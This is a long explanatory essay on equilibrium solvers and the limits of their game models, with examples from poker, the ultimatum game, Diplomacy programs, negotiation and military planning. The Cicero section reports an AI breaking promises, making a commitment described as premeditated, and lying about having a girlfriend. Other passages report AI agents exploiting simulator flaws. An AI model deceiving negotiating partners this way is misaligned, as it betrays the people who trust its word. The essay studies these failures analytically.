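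Three sellers share the ring, which is numbered like a clock face. One seller's solver returns an equilibrium with sellers at 12, 4 and 8 o'clock and puts her at 12. Another's returns 1, 5 and 9 and puts him at 1. Both follow an exact equilibrium but end up next to each other, while a third seller at 6 or 7 has most of the ring to himself.

Equilibria are also harder to find in these games. Nobody knows a fast general method for two-player games that are not zero-sum. Three-player zero-sum games are at least as hard, because we can turn any two-player game into one by adding a dummy player who makes no decisions and whose payoff is the negative of the other two players' total. CFR still drives each player's average regret towards zero, but low regret no longer implies a guaranteed value.

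### What Pluribus showed

Brown and Sandholm built Pluribus, a six-player poker program. They argued that no game-theoretic solution was clearly the right target with six players, so they aimed to beat strong humans consistently. Like Libratus, Pluribus used a form of CFR to compute a blueprint and refined it during play. Computing the blueprint took eight days on one server and cost about $144 in rented computing.

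In the main experiment, one copy of Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five professionals at a time, drawn from a group of 13 who had each won more than a million dollars at poker. After a statistical correction for luck, Pluribus won 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, which Brown and Sandholm describe as a very high rate for six-player poker. The standard error was 25 thousandths, so the evidence that Pluribus was winning is fairly good ($p=0.028$), but the size of its advantage is uncertain. In a second experiment, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of the program and lost an average of 32 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 15 thousandths.

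The first experiment, in which one copy of Pluribus played five humans, matters more for equilibrium selection because in the other, five of the six players followed the same strategy. The lone Pluribus still won against five people who had learned poker independently. Any mismatch between its strategy and theirs did not do it serious harm, whether or not they were playing close to an equilibrium.

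Poker is a favourable case, however. The rules forbid collusion, so six-player poker gives players little to coordinate on, and Pluribus never had to reach an agreement with another player. Its success shows that self-play can work well without a guarantee in some games with many players, but it is little evidence about games in which a player who can't find a partner loses.

### The price of assuming that people want only money

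A negotiator also has to guess what the other side wants. In the *ultimatum game*, a proposer offers a responder a share of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, they split the money as proposed, and if she refuses, neither gets anything.

Suppose the sum is $100, split in whole dollars, and the game model assumes that both people care only about their own money. The standard solution works backwards from the last move. The responder gains by accepting any positive amount, so the proposer should offer $1 and expect to keep $99. The game has other Nash equilibria, including an even split with a responder who would refuse anything less. Working backwards rules them out because carrying out the threat to refuse would cost the responder money.

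People do reject low offers in the ultimatum game. Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen (2004) combined 75 results from 37 papers and found that proposers offered 40% of the total on average and responders rejected 16% of offers. Schank and Miller (2026), in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, summarize several such meta-analyses, in which the average offer was 41.5% and the smallest share people would accept averaged 27.1%. The most common offer was half, and fewer than 4% of offers were for a tenth or less.

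The rejection rate falls roughly linearly as the offer rises, from nearly everyone when the offer is nothing to almost no one when it is half. Assuming the decline is exactly linear gives these averages.

| Offer | Chance of acceptance | Selfish model's forecast for proposer | Proposer's average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 2% | $99 | $1.98 |
| $10 | 20% | $90 | $18 |
| $20 | 40% | $80 | $32 |
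| $30 | 60% | $70 | $42 |
| $40 | 80% | $60 | $48 |
| $50 | 100% | $50 | $50 |

The line is an approximation, but it implies a rejection rate of 17% at the average offer, close to the 16% observed. A proposer who trusts the solver gets about $2 on average instead of the predicted $99, when he could have had $50.

In the zero-sum security game, a defender who misjudged the attacker's motives still got at least her guaranteed value. The proposer's guaranteed value is zero whatever he offers, because the responder can always refuse, so he has to predict which offers she will accept.

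Practice does not make responders behave as the selfish model predicts. Cooper and Dutcher (2011), in *The dynamics of responder behavior in ultimatum games*, pooled data from seven papers in which people played repeatedly with different partners. With experience, responders became more likely to reject low offers and to accept high ones. Oosterbeek and colleagues found fewer rejections when more money was at stake, which is somewhat closer to the selfish model's prediction.

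A correction fitted to one group may be wrong for another. CORE Econ's *Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* compares Kenyan farmers with American students. Nobody in either group accepted an offer of zero, but the farmers were more likely to reject low offers, and almost half of them rejected 30%. Bargaining software tuned on the students would offer the farmers too little.

### Diplomacy: when self-play learns its own customs

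The most thorough experiments on solvers in games with partly shared interests used the board game Diplomacy, and most date from 2021 to 2024. AI systems have improved greatly since then, but a solver still cannot predict which equilibrium the other players will follow just by running on a faster computer.

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 "supply centres", and whoever controls 18 wins. All players reveal their orders at the same time. A unit can move, hold or support another unit, including one that belongs to another player. Support works only if it exactly matches the order it supports, so two allies who want to attack a third player must agree on who attacks, who supports and where. Players normally talk privately before each turn, but in the "no-press" version they cannot send messages and have to signal through their moves.

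Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained a program called DORA without records of human games. At each position, DORA computed an approximate equilibrium for the current turn, using a neural network's estimates of how good the resulting positions would be. It then trained its networks on the result. The researchers proved that an idealized version of this method reaches a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games.

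DORA first played a popular two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria. Top players could practise against it as much as they liked before the matches that counted. Over 26 games, DORA scored 78% after a correction for luck.

Each test in the seven-player game put one copy of a program among six copies of another. If the programs were equally good, the lone copy would score 14.3%. SearchBot is an earlier program built on records of human play. The "human-start" program used DORA's basic training method but began with networks trained on human games, and it kept drawing its candidate moves from those networks during training.

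| Lone program | Six opponents | Lone program's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from the second run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Human-start | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human-start | DORA | 3.2% |

The programs in the two middle rows used the same algorithm and rules and differed only in their random starting point, yet each did badly among copies of the other. Bakhtin and colleagues concluded that separate runs had probably settled on different equilibria, and that some of these suit human-like players much better than others.

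The game model was completely accurate, since the rules of Diplomacy are as well defined as those of poker. More training would not have reliably fixed the problem, because DORA lacked information about the customs of the people it would play with, and self-play cannot supply that. For example, a program that learned to communicate entirely by self-play would have no reason to end up speaking English.

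### Keeping a strategy close to human play

A program that imitates people would follow their customs, but in complicated games such programs tend to play worse than the people they copy. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) combines imitation with equilibrium search in a method called piKL, which can be used in Diplomacy.

1. A neural network learns from human games to predict what people do. Its predictions, written $\tau(a)$ for an action $a$, are the "anchor".
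2. On each turn, the program takes up to 30 of the likeliest actions for every player from this network.
3. A second network, also trained on human games, estimates how well each player will do after any combination of these actions.
4. The program simulates the turn many times. Each player shifts towards actions that have done well, as in CFR, but pays a penalty for straying from the anchor.
5. The program averages each player's strategy over all the simulations and plays its own part.

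In step 4, each player with strategy $\pi$ maximizes

$$u(\pi)-\lambda\sum_a\pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)}$$

where $u$ is the expected score. The sum is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero when $\pi$ and $\tau$ are the same, and it grows very large if the player often does something people almost never do. If $Q(a)$ is the average score from action $a$ against the others' play, the best strategy is

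$$\pi(a)\propto\tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$$

Imagine that people in some position support an ally 90% of the time and attack him 10% of the time, and that the program's estimates are a score of 0.20 for supporting and 0.25 for attacking. With $\lambda=0.1$ the program attacks 15% of the time, and with $\lambda=0.01$ it attacks 94% of the time. A large $\lambda$ produces an imitator, and a $\lambda$ of zero gives ordinary equilibrium search. (If the anchor treats all actions as equally likely, the method yields a form of quantal response.)

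Jacob and colleagues tested piKL's predictions on 226 held-out human games and its play in 700 games against six copies of the imitator. With $\lambda=0.1$, it predicted human orders about as well as the imitator did and scored 1.4 times as much. With $\lambda=0.001$, it scored slightly higher than search without a penalty and predicted human orders better. In a two-player zero-sum game, the penalty can only weaken the strategy, since it pulls play away from equilibrium by an amount that depends on $\lambda$. In these games a mild penalty improved the score, presumably because the opponents also played like humans.

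*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) added the penalty to self-play training. Its program, Diplodocus, learned the value of positions by assuming that play would continue in a strong but recognizably human way. It also replaced the single $\lambda$ with a range, so that it modeled some players as staying close to human conventions and others as mostly maximizing points. Diplodocus itself played with a $\lambda$ at the bottom of the range, which let it predict conventional players while playing less conventionally than they did.

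The tournament had 200 no-press games and 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one program, and each of the four programs played 50 games. The people knew that one player was a program but not which one. They earned an hourly wage, which removed one reason to collude. The ranking covers the 43 participants, human or program, who played at least five games.

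| Program | How it learned | Average score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with a stronger pull towards human play | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play with a weaker pull for some simulated players | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Best response to an imitator of human play | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play alone | 13% | 32 |

The standard errors are three or four percentage points, so the gap between Diplodocus and DORA is unlikely to be chance. But Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the tournament does not prove Diplodocus is better than the best humans, or even clearly better than BRBot. A contractor also ended many of the first 80 or so games too early. DORA's 13% is close to an equal share of the points, so self-play alone produced a roughly average player in this group, whereas in the two-player game it had produced one that beat the best players.

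Three experts also reviewed the games without knowing which program was which. All three picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest program and a version of it as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

The method needs records of how people play. Diplomacy websites have plenty, but there are far fewer records of merger or ceasefire negotiations, and those may come from people with different customs. The anchor is a model of people's behaviour, so it can be wrong in the same ways as a security planner's model of an attacker.

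### Cicero: how honest, and how persuasive?

Meta extended this work to the full game, with conversation, in 2022. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes the program, Cicero, which combined a language model with piKL-style planning. Cicero inferred from the conversation what the other players were likely to do, planned its own moves, and then wrote messages to suit the plan. In 40 games in an anonymous online league, it scored more than twice the human average and finished in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game.

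Meta tried hard to make Cicero honest and publicized the effort, but *AI Deception* (2023), a survey by Park and colleagues, argues that the effort failed. They found several kinds of deception in Cicero's games that Meta's paper had not reported. In one game, playing France, Cicero made a commitment that they say it never intended to keep, and it won with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up. Elsewhere it broke agreements and lied to a human player about having a girlfriend.

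Some of Cicero's broken promises have a more innocent explanation. Cicero based its messages on its planned moves, so a message could match the plan when it was sent and become false when the plan changed. The difference hardly matters to the player who relied on the promise. But *AI Deception* makes a more serious charge about one commitment, which it calls premeditated, and a change of plan would not explain Cicero's false claim to have a girlfriend.

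In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tested Cicero in two dozen new games with people, with more than 200 hours of human play. Players marked the messages they thought were lies and guessed which opponents were programs. To detect broken promises automatically, the researchers trained software to identify the moves promised in messages, then compared them with the moves the sender made. They counted a message as persuasive if the recipient dropped an earlier plan and did what the sender had asked.

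Cicero won nearly every game, even against top players. But it deceived people less than human players did, persuaded them less, and was easy to recognize as a program. Wongkamjan and colleagues describe its messages as transactional, with little of the alliance-building that the best human players excel at.

Park and colleagues show that Cicero deceived people, which is compatible with Wongkamjan and colleagues' finding that it did so less than its human opponents. The lower rate could mean that the honesty training worked or that Cicero was bad at lying. Wongkamjan and colleagues lean towards the second explanation.

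To measure how much conversation contributed to Cicero's results, researchers ran 180 games between copies of it in which three of the seven players could send messages and the other four could not. The best form of messaging added 0.2 supply centres, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 0.9, while starting as France instead of Russia added 2.8. Messages may matter more against humans. Still, Cicero seems to have won mainly by choosing good moves, so its record is weaker evidence of negotiating skill than the headlines suggested. Cicero also dates from 2022, and language models have advanced so far since then that its weak persuasion is little evidence of what a current model could do.

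*Should I Trust You?* (2025) uses Cicero's estimates of how much each outcome is worth to warn recipients about proposals that are likely to be deceptive. A negotiator could similarly use a solver to check offers they receive, although its estimates would cover only what counts as winning in the game model.

### Bluffing somebody you will meet again

Poker players have to bluff. As Brown and Sandholm point out, if a player bets only with the best possible hand, her opponents will learn to fold whenever she bets. In a simple case, the pot is 100 chips and a player who has either a certain winner or nothing bets 100 on the last round. If a fraction $f$ of her bets are bluffs, an opponent who calls earns on average

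$$200f-100(1-f)$$

This is zero when $f=1/3$, so in equilibrium one bet in three is a bluff. A failed bluff loses her 100 chips, and the game model includes that loss. An angry opponent may call more often afterwards, but with $f=1/3$ he gains nothing by it.

Compare a buyer who tells a regular supplier about a cheaper quote that doesn't exist. If the supplier believes it, the buyer saves $10,000. Suppose that the relationship is worth $5,000 to the buyer on each later deal, compared with using somebody else, and that after every deal there is a 90% chance of another. The expected value of the later deals is

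$$5{,}000\times(0.9+0.9^2+0.9^3+\dots)=45{,}000$$

If the supplier discovers the bluff and ends the relationship, the buyer loses the relationship's full value. If she saves the $10,000 either way, the bluff is worthwhile only when the chance of discovery is below 22%. At 50%, she loses $12,500 on average. In a model that covers only the current deal, discovery costs nothing, so the solver recommends the bluff however likely discovery is. That recommendation is correct for the deal as modeled, but the planner left out the supplier's power to take his business elsewhere.

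Past deals affect how people negotiate, even with strangers. Cooper and Dutcher found that responders were less likely to accept a given offer if their previous offer, from a different person, had been larger. A one-deal model misses this effect because it assumes that negotiators have no history.

The Diplomacy results don't show how much losing trust harms a negotiator over a longer period. Cicero's league and the Diplodocus tournament were both anonymous, so a player whom Cicero betrayed could retaliate for the rest of that game but could not refuse to deal with it in the next one. For those games, a model that stopped at the end of the game was right. But if a company makes offers under its own name, a party it betrays can refuse to deal with it again.

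Putting the later deals into the model corrects the payoffs but brings back the problem of the two data formats. When patient players expect to keep meeting, a wide range of behaviour can be an equilibrium, from strict honesty to routine bluffing that both sides allow for. The planner would still have to find out which of these customs the supplier follows.

It may be simpler to delete false statements from the company's own list of moves before solving, or to have the software refer them to a person. The planner should leave the supplier's possible bluffs in the model, since the Leduc results suggest that omitting an opponent's moves is the more dangerous mistake. Honesty may still cost the company something, but the planner can estimate how much for a single deal by solving the model with and without the company's own bluffs, which is much easier than estimating what a supplier's trust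 is worth.

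## Military planning: what solvers are asked to do and what their models leave out

A military planner faces both the port defender's problem and the negotiator's. During a battle, the two sides want nearly opposite things, so a zero-sum game may describe it well. Before the battle, both governments usually want to avoid a ruinous war, and a zero-sum game cannot represent that common interest. The Pentagon has paid for research on equilibrium solvers for planning since 2018, and in May 2026 it invited companies to supply a working one.

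### The public record

Tuomas Sandholm founded Strategy Robot in early 2018 to apply the methods behind Libratus to defence. Carnegie Mellon University reported that Strategy Robot and a sister company hold exclusive licences to Libratus's technology. Mönch's *Poker Robot Implementing Defense Innovation Unit Programme* reported that in August 2018 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, awarded Strategy Robot a \$10 million contract to try its algorithms on military simulations. Card Player's *Poker Bot Technology Being Applied By US Military* names the Army as the customer.

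The \$10 million was a ceiling for two years' work, and it is unclear how much of it the Army spent. Sweetspot's contracts database page *STRATEGY ROBOT INC* lists \$9.0 million in total federal commitments to the company, but the agencies shown there account for only \$3.0 million.

Also in 2018, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, opened a programme called SI3-CMD to find out whether recent work on imperfect-information games could help with military decisions. Bournemouth University (2018), which advertised the call to its researchers, listed \$500,000 for an eight-month feasibility study and another \$500,000 for a ten-month proof of concept. DARPA's *Serial Interactions in Imperfect Information Games Applied to Complex Military Decision Making* lists challenges including several interacting parties, continuous quantities of resources and extremely large numbers of options. Two-player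 poker has only the last of these. The programme is complete, but DARPA's page gives no results.

Strategy Robot had a \$2.7 million Air Force contract from December 2020 to August 2022. Its proposal, which HigherGov reproduces, mentions work since November 2018 on an Air Force planning problem for the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. In it, the company argues that most military situations are imperfect-information games, and that planners who rely on simulations, tabletop exercises or "gut feel" explore both sides' options poorly. In 2023 the Pentagon gave Sandholm a research fellowship worth \$3 million over five years. Carnegie Mellon University's *DOD Selects Sandholm for Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellows* describes the fellowship's subject as game theory for planning against intelligent adversaries, from single engagements up to national strategy.

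Nobody has said publicly whether a solver has guided a military operation. Spice (2020), in *Sandholm Wins AAAI Engelmore Award*, wrote that Strategy Robot "develops and fields" products for defence and intelligence, but did not name any. The Defense Innovation Unit's *Annual Report 2020* describes three AI systems that moved into wider use that year: a display of air threats, a tool for checking aircraft configurations and software that assesses damage after disasters. A secret system would not appear in such a report, so the absence of a solver is only weak evidence that none was in use.

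The dollar amounts are slightly more informative. Spending can rise steeply when one of the unit's prototypes becomes a working system. The air-threat display, for example, began as a \$2 million prototype and led to an agreement worth up to \$100 million. No follow-on contract of that size for Strategy Robot is public, so its publicly visible work looks like research and prototypes.

### The 2026 request

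The buyer in May 2026 was the Strategic Capabilities Office, according to Govly's *SBIR Solicitation*. Proposals were due by June 24. Sweetspot's *Game-Theoretic AI for Robust Course of Action (COA) Generation and Wargaming* (2026) reports that applicants needed an existing mature prototype and had to document its performance against expert human teams. No award had become public by early December.

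The text, as G2Xchange reproduces it, calls for software that computes approximate Nash equilibria of large zero-sum games with imperfect information. The software should learn strategies for Blue (the home side) and Red (the enemy) together, through self-play in detailed simulators and without prior assumptions about the enemy's tactics. It should produce better plans than expert planners do, and the most important test is whether those plans defeat experienced red teams, the people who play the enemy in exercises.

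There are good reasons for each of these terms. Self-play doesn't need a data set of future wars, which nobody has. Human planners have time to examine only a tiny fraction of what either side could do. An enemy can change its tactics after the software is finished, and the methods that predicted attackers in the treasure-guarding experiments needed hundreds of recorded choices. A zero-sum solution, like the defender's in the two-site game, doesn't depend on predicting what the enemy will do.

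For some problems this is a strong argument. If two air forces are already fighting and each cares mainly about destroying more aircraft than it loses, an equilibrium strategy is probably a sensible goal. The Pentagon also wants the software to run on a few ordinary computers, which is less far-fetched now that Ataraxos has become the best Stratego player for a few thousand dollars. It also wants the program to give a usable answer whenever somebody stops it, and better answers the longer it runs, though longer runs would reduce only solver error.

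### A crisis in which both sides can lose

Suppose that Blue and Red have forces facing each other across a border. Each decides whether to wait or to strike, without seeing the other's choice. A side that strikes alone gains a military advantage worth 4, and the other side loses 4. If both strike or both wait, neither gains an advantage. A planner who counts only the military balance has a zero-sum game with these payoffs for Blue:

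| | Red waits | Red strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **Blue waits** | 0 | −4 |
| **Blue strikes** | 4 | 0 |

Striking earns Blue 4 more than waiting, whatever Red does. The same is true for Red, so the only equilibrium is for both to strike, and the solver forecasts a result of 0.

Now add the cost of the war. Suppose it costs each side 10, whoever starts it. Blue's payoff comes first.

| | Red waits | Red strikes |
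|---|---|---|
| **Blue waits** | 0, 0 | −14, −6 |
| **Blue strikes** | −6, −14 | −10, −10 |

Blue does better by striking if Red strikes, but by waiting if Red waits, because a successful surprise attack now leaves Blue with −6. There are two equilibria in which each side has a definite plan, one with no war, which both sides prefer, and one with a war in which each side loses 10.

Entering Blue's full losses into the zero-sum solver doesn't help. A zero-sum model treats Blue's loss as Red's gain, so it scores war as a gain for Red, when Red would actually lose 10. The modelled Red therefore always strikes, and the solver's solution is for Blue to strike as well.

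| Game model | Recommended move for Blue | Forecast for Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Military balance only, zero-sum | Strike | 0 |
| Blue's full losses, zero-sum | Strike | −10 |
| Both sides' full losses | Wait if Red will wait, strike if Red will strike | 0 or −10 |

The guarantee holds in the real game. Striking gives Blue the highest guaranteed value because its worst outcome is −10, compared with −14 for waiting. This would still be true if war were far more destructive. If war meant a loss of 1,000 for each side, Blue's worst outcome would be −1,000 from striking and −1,004 from waiting, so Blue would still start the war if it chose its strategy by guaranteed value, even though the difference is only 4.

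To choose sensibly, Blue has to estimate the probability $q$ that Red will strike. Waiting is better when

$$-14q>-6(1-q)-10q\quad\Rightarrow\quad q<0.6$$

With a war cost of 1,000, the threshold rises to 0.996, so Blue should wait unless it is almost certain that Red is about to attack. To apply this rule, Blue has to forecast Red's behaviour, which the zero-sum approach was supposed to make unnecessary.

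The result depends on the advantage of striking first. If a surprise attack gained nothing, waiting would never be worse for Blue than striking, and a solver with the full payoffs could safely recommend waiting. Hardening airfields or dispersing aircraft may therefore help more in such a crisis than a better solver would.

The same structure can appear inside an ongoing war, even if the software only plans battles and elected leaders decide whether to go to war. A plan that destroys the enemy's missile bases may look excellent when judged by the military balance, but it may also convince the enemy that its nuclear weapons will be attacked next. Leaders can deal with the cases they think of by deleting those strikes from Blue's list of moves before the solver runs. Because these are Blue's own moves, deleting them doesn't undermine the guarantee for the moves that remain, as with a negotiator's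 bluffs.

A solver accounts for a loss that both sides would share, such as a wider war, only if somebody puts it into the payoffs. In July 2026 US Special Operations Command asked for software to plan for swarms of at least 200 drones, with game-theoretic plans for both sides. Sweetspot's *Replanning for Evasive Autonomy to Counter Threats* (2026) lists as a requirement that the contractor turn the commander's intent into a formal utility function. A commander who orders a unit to hold a strait doesn't normally say how many drones the strait is worth, let alone how many points to subtract for a wider war. The choice of objective can matter a great deal. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a wargame between language models, which are a different technology from equilibrium solvers, where nuclear attacks occurred only after the researchers told Red to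 settle the dispute on its own terms.

### Hypergames

The models so far assume that both sides agree about what game they are playing. In 1977 Peter Bennett introduced *hypergames* for situations where they don't. A hypergame is a set of games, one for each side, showing the players, moves and payoffs as that side sees them. Each side chooses a strategy that makes sense in its own game, and the analyst works out the result of playing those strategies against each other.

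Take the crisis again, with a war that actually lowers each side's payoff by 10. Blue assumes that everybody knows this, expects Red to wait and therefore waits. But Red thinks that a war would lower Blue's payoff by only 2. In Red's version of the game, if Red waits, Blue gets $4-2=2$ by striking and 0 by waiting. If Red strikes, Blue loses 2 by striking and 6 by waiting. Blue would do better by striking in either case, so Red expects an attack and strikes. Both sides solved their own game correctly, but they end up in a war neither wanted, with payoffs of −14 for Blue and −6 for Red.

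Later writers call this a *first-level* hypergame, because neither side realises that the other sees a different game. If at least one side realises this, the hypergame is *second-level*. If Blue finds out what Red believes, it could strike too and lose 10 instead of 14. Blue would do much better to convince Red that Blue would lose 10 in a war, since both could then wait. A solver working on Blue's original game can't find this option, because the game has no move for changing Red's mind.

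Ordinary game theory can represent uncertainty about payoffs by adding a chance event that determines the true payoffs, but someone has to list the possibilities and give each a probability. Hypergames also cover cases where one side has never considered a move the other is about to make.

Bennett and Malcolm Dando used the method in 1979 to study the fall of France in 1940. In the Allied commanders' game, the Germans could attack the fortified Maginot Line or come through the plains of Belgium. The Allies trusted the Line to hold, so sending their best divisions into Belgium was reasonable. The German commanders' game included a third move, an armoured attack through the wooded hills of the Ardennes, which the Allies thought unsuitable for a large mechanised force. The Germans crossed the Meuse at Sedan on May 13, reached the Channel a week later and cut off the armies in Belgium.

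Better estimates of the payoffs in the Allied game would not have helped, because that game left out the decisive move, the German attack through the Ardennes. But a planner in 1940 could have written down the German game only by already knowing about the attack. In 1938 General André Prételat had run a map exercise on such an attack and estimated that the Germans would reach the Meuse in 60 hours, which is about how long they took. The French high command did not act on his estimate. With hypergame analysis, the planners would at least have had to ask what the Germans thought they could do and give a reason for leaving out Prételat's attack.

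A solver can usefully combine Red's moves in ways that nobody expected. But even if it makes no prior assumptions about enemy tactics, as promised, somebody still has to decide which units Red has, how far its weapons reach, what its sensors can detect and which ground its vehicles can cross. An Allied solver whose model left out a route through the Ardennes would have missed the German attack there, even with no assumptions about German tactics.

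The Pentagon also wants the software to build plans from modular components that match military doctrine, so that the plans are understandable, and this could make the problem worse. Restricting Blue this way is probably fairly harmless, judging by the Leduc poker experiments. But if programmers also build Red's strategies from standard components, they leave out whatever an unconventional enemy might do, and Blue's guarantee no longer covers it. Contractors would do better to apply the requirement only to Blue.

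### Learning the simulator

The moves and payoffs of the game model would come from a combat simulator, and any optimiser tends to favour plans that the simulator overrates. Imagine 100 plans that would each actually win half the time, and a simulator that estimates each plan's chances with a random error, typically of about 5 percentage points. The plan that looks best will on average have an estimated win rate of about 62%, although it is no better than the others. With 10,000 such plans, its estimated win rate will average about 69%. Searching more plans therefore makes the forecast for the chosen plan less accurate, unless the simulator also improves.

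Self-play complicates this because Red is also searching for simulator errors that favour it. These errors may partly cancel in the forecast, but both sides can still spend their training learning to use, and defend against, tactics that would not work outside the simulator.

In a well-known case published in 2019, OpenAI researchers used self-play to train teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in a world with movable boxes and ramps. After the hiders learned to lock the ramps in place, the seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the hiders' shelter, because the simulator let an agent move while holding the box beneath it. In some runs, the hiders exploited the contact physics to push ramps out of the playing area. The programmers had not noticed that the simulator allowed these moves.

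In August 2020, a program from Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot five fights to none in a simulated air combat contest that DARPA organised. The program relied heavily on head-on gun attacks, which US training rules forbid because of the danger of collision. The simulator also gave it the exact position of its opponent at every moment. In a real fight, a pilot or sensor has to find that out, so the victory depended partly on information that would be missing.

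DARPA went on to test AI pilots in a modified F-16, with more encouraging results. After the first flights in December 2022, the team reported some differences from the simulations but no major problems. By the end of 2023, the aircraft had flown mock dogfights against a human pilot in another F-16. Reaching that stage took 21 test flights and changes to more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software.

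These programs used reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and did not compute equilibria, but an equilibrium solver trained in a simulator depends on the simulator in the same way. The flight tests show that strategies from a simulator can carry over to the real world when engineers understand the physics well and can keep testing on real aircraft. The Pentagon wants its software to scale from individual aircraft to thousands of units over long periods, but engineers do not understand a whole campaign that well and cannot repeat one to correct the code, as they could with 21 test flights.

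Developers can check one model against another. In a related DARPA project, companies were to build simplified models that score battle plans many times faster than real time. DARPA (2025) told applicants they could use any technology that met its speed requirement, provided they could validate it against a trusted physics simulator. Validation is a reasonable test of whether the fast model copies the simulator, but if the simulator has the wrong range for an enemy missile, an accurate copy will have the same error.

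Self-play also brings ordinary solver error, so a contractor who promises self-play has not promised an equilibrium, even of the simulated war. One family of methods, policy space response oracles (PSRO), repeatedly trains a new best response to a growing collection of strategies. It is guaranteed to approach an equilibrium but is too slow for large games. *Pipeline PSRO* shows that two earlier ways of speeding it up fail to converge even in small games, and proposes a third that runs the training in parallel.

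### Beating the red team

Human opponents can catch some of these failures because they don't have to share the software's assumptions about good play. Libratus's opponents, for example, found bet sizes that it handled badly. The Pentagon's emphasis on defeating experienced red teams is much better than accepting the software's estimate of its exploitability.

A red team that plays in a simulator can use only the moves the simulator accepts. In 1981 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat entered a national tournament of Trillion Credit Squadron, a wargame in which players design fleets of spaceships under a long set of rules. His program, EURISKO, tested designs in simulated battles and settled on a large number of slow, heavily armed ships. It beat experienced players who had brought more conventional fleets. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and it won again with a new design. EURISKO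 found better strategies than the human experts under the game's rules, but its victories were no evidence that a real fleet should be built that way.

The organisers can also restrict the red team. In Millennium Challenge 2002, a very large US exercise, the retired Marine general Paul Van Riper commanded the enemy. He sent orders by motorcycle messenger so that Blue could not intercept them, and early in the exercise he sank much of the American fleet with missiles and small boats. The organisers refloated the ships and then limited what he could do. Organisers can have good reasons for this, and in this case thousands of people were waiting to train with those ships. But a planning engine that beat the restricted Van Riper would not have been tested against an enemy without those limits.

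A red team also plays for the victory conditions it receives. If the crisis game is scored by the military balance, a good red team would strike every time, and so would the software. They would draw, and nobody would learn that both sides should have waited.

### What the Air Force does now

In 2019 the Air Force Research Laboratory asked the research organisation RAND where AI could help with command and control, which means planning and directing operations. Walsh, Menthe and colleagues (2021) responded in *Exploring the Feasibility and Utility of Machine Learning-Assisted Command and Control* with a method for matching problems to AI systems. They rated games and military tasks on ten problem characteristics and asked a panel of experts which AI capabilities each characteristic requires. Their case studies covered planning air attacks, controlling sensors and rescuing isolated personnel.

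Two of the ten characteristics are particularly awkward for an equilibrium solver: how clear the goals are, and how quickly the situation changes enough to make earlier tactics and learning outdated. Walsh and colleagues give the example of knowledge that should stay valid for at least two weeks but probably not for more than a month. The rules of poker don't change, so a strategy doesn't become outdated during the months it takes to compute. A game model of that military situation, including all its estimates, would need rebuilding every few weeks.

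The study's companion volume concluded that military command is very different from the games developers use to train and demonstrate AI, and that it needs different systems. Solvers have become far stronger since 2021, but this hasn't made commanders' goals any clearer.

The Air Force's current system, WarMatrix, leaves most of the strategy to people. It was first used in a two-week wargame that ended on March 27, 2026, in which more than 150 participants played more than six moves, each covering 24 hours of simulated war. The U.S. Air Force's *USAF GE 26 showcases new AI-enabled WarMatrix wargaming capability* describes software that connects existing models and data, speeds up analysis and records who decided what, while human judgment stays central to planning and deciding outcomes. Losey (2026), in *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*, reports that an Air Force official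 predicted on November 30 that AI would transform military wargames in the coming years.

The U.S. Air Force's slides, *Department of the Air Force AI Strategy Fast Follow-Project WarMatrix*, place "Game Theory & Reinforcement Learning" next to plan generation in a diagram of WarMatrix. They also list AI plan generation as a line of development, but don't specify which methods it will use. Nothing the Air Force has published describes WarMatrix as an equilibrium solver. According to the slides, WarMatrix cut the time needed to develop wargames and operational plans by 70% to 80%. Previously, a wargame could take 12 to 18 months.

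WarMatrix also shows that planners can depend on a simulator before they use a solver. According to the slides, software decides the result of every engagement, using a combat simulator called AFSIM and data on some 22,000 platforms. Officers who play in it week after week will learn what works in AFSIM. They pose less risk than an optimiser, because they try far fewer plans and may recognise an absurd result. If the Air Force later adds a solver that tries millions of plans, errors in AFSIM that never mattered before could determine which plan looks best.

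Planners could use faster solvers to examine the model itself instead of searching it more deeply. The research organisation MITRE has given the Joint Staff a tool, SMACS, that combines game theory with random sampling. Planners enter many different guesses and look at the range of results. One of the tool's developers says the aim is to find bounds for the answer, "not necessarily to find a specific answer".

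DARPA's newest programme in this area, DISCORD, also avoids relying on a single plan. DARPA (2026) published the call in May, and Govly describes the goal as a portfolio of diverse strategies, generated from live sensor data and detailed simulation, that commanders can switch between as conditions change. Live data could reveal some errors in the simulator, such as a top speed set too low for an enemy aircraft. But the portfolio offers less protection than it may seem to if all its strategies come from one simulator. If the Allies in 1940 had held ten different plans, each from a model without a road through the Ardennes, switching between them would not have prepared them for the German attack there.

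## Testing a strategy for exploitable weaknesses

Before relying on a computed strategy, people need to know how much it could lose to an opponent determined to exploit it. Matches against strong opponents are not enough to show this, because a strategy can win most of its matches and still be easy to beat. Most of the famous results for game-playing programs are match results.

### Winning a tournament with a bad strategy

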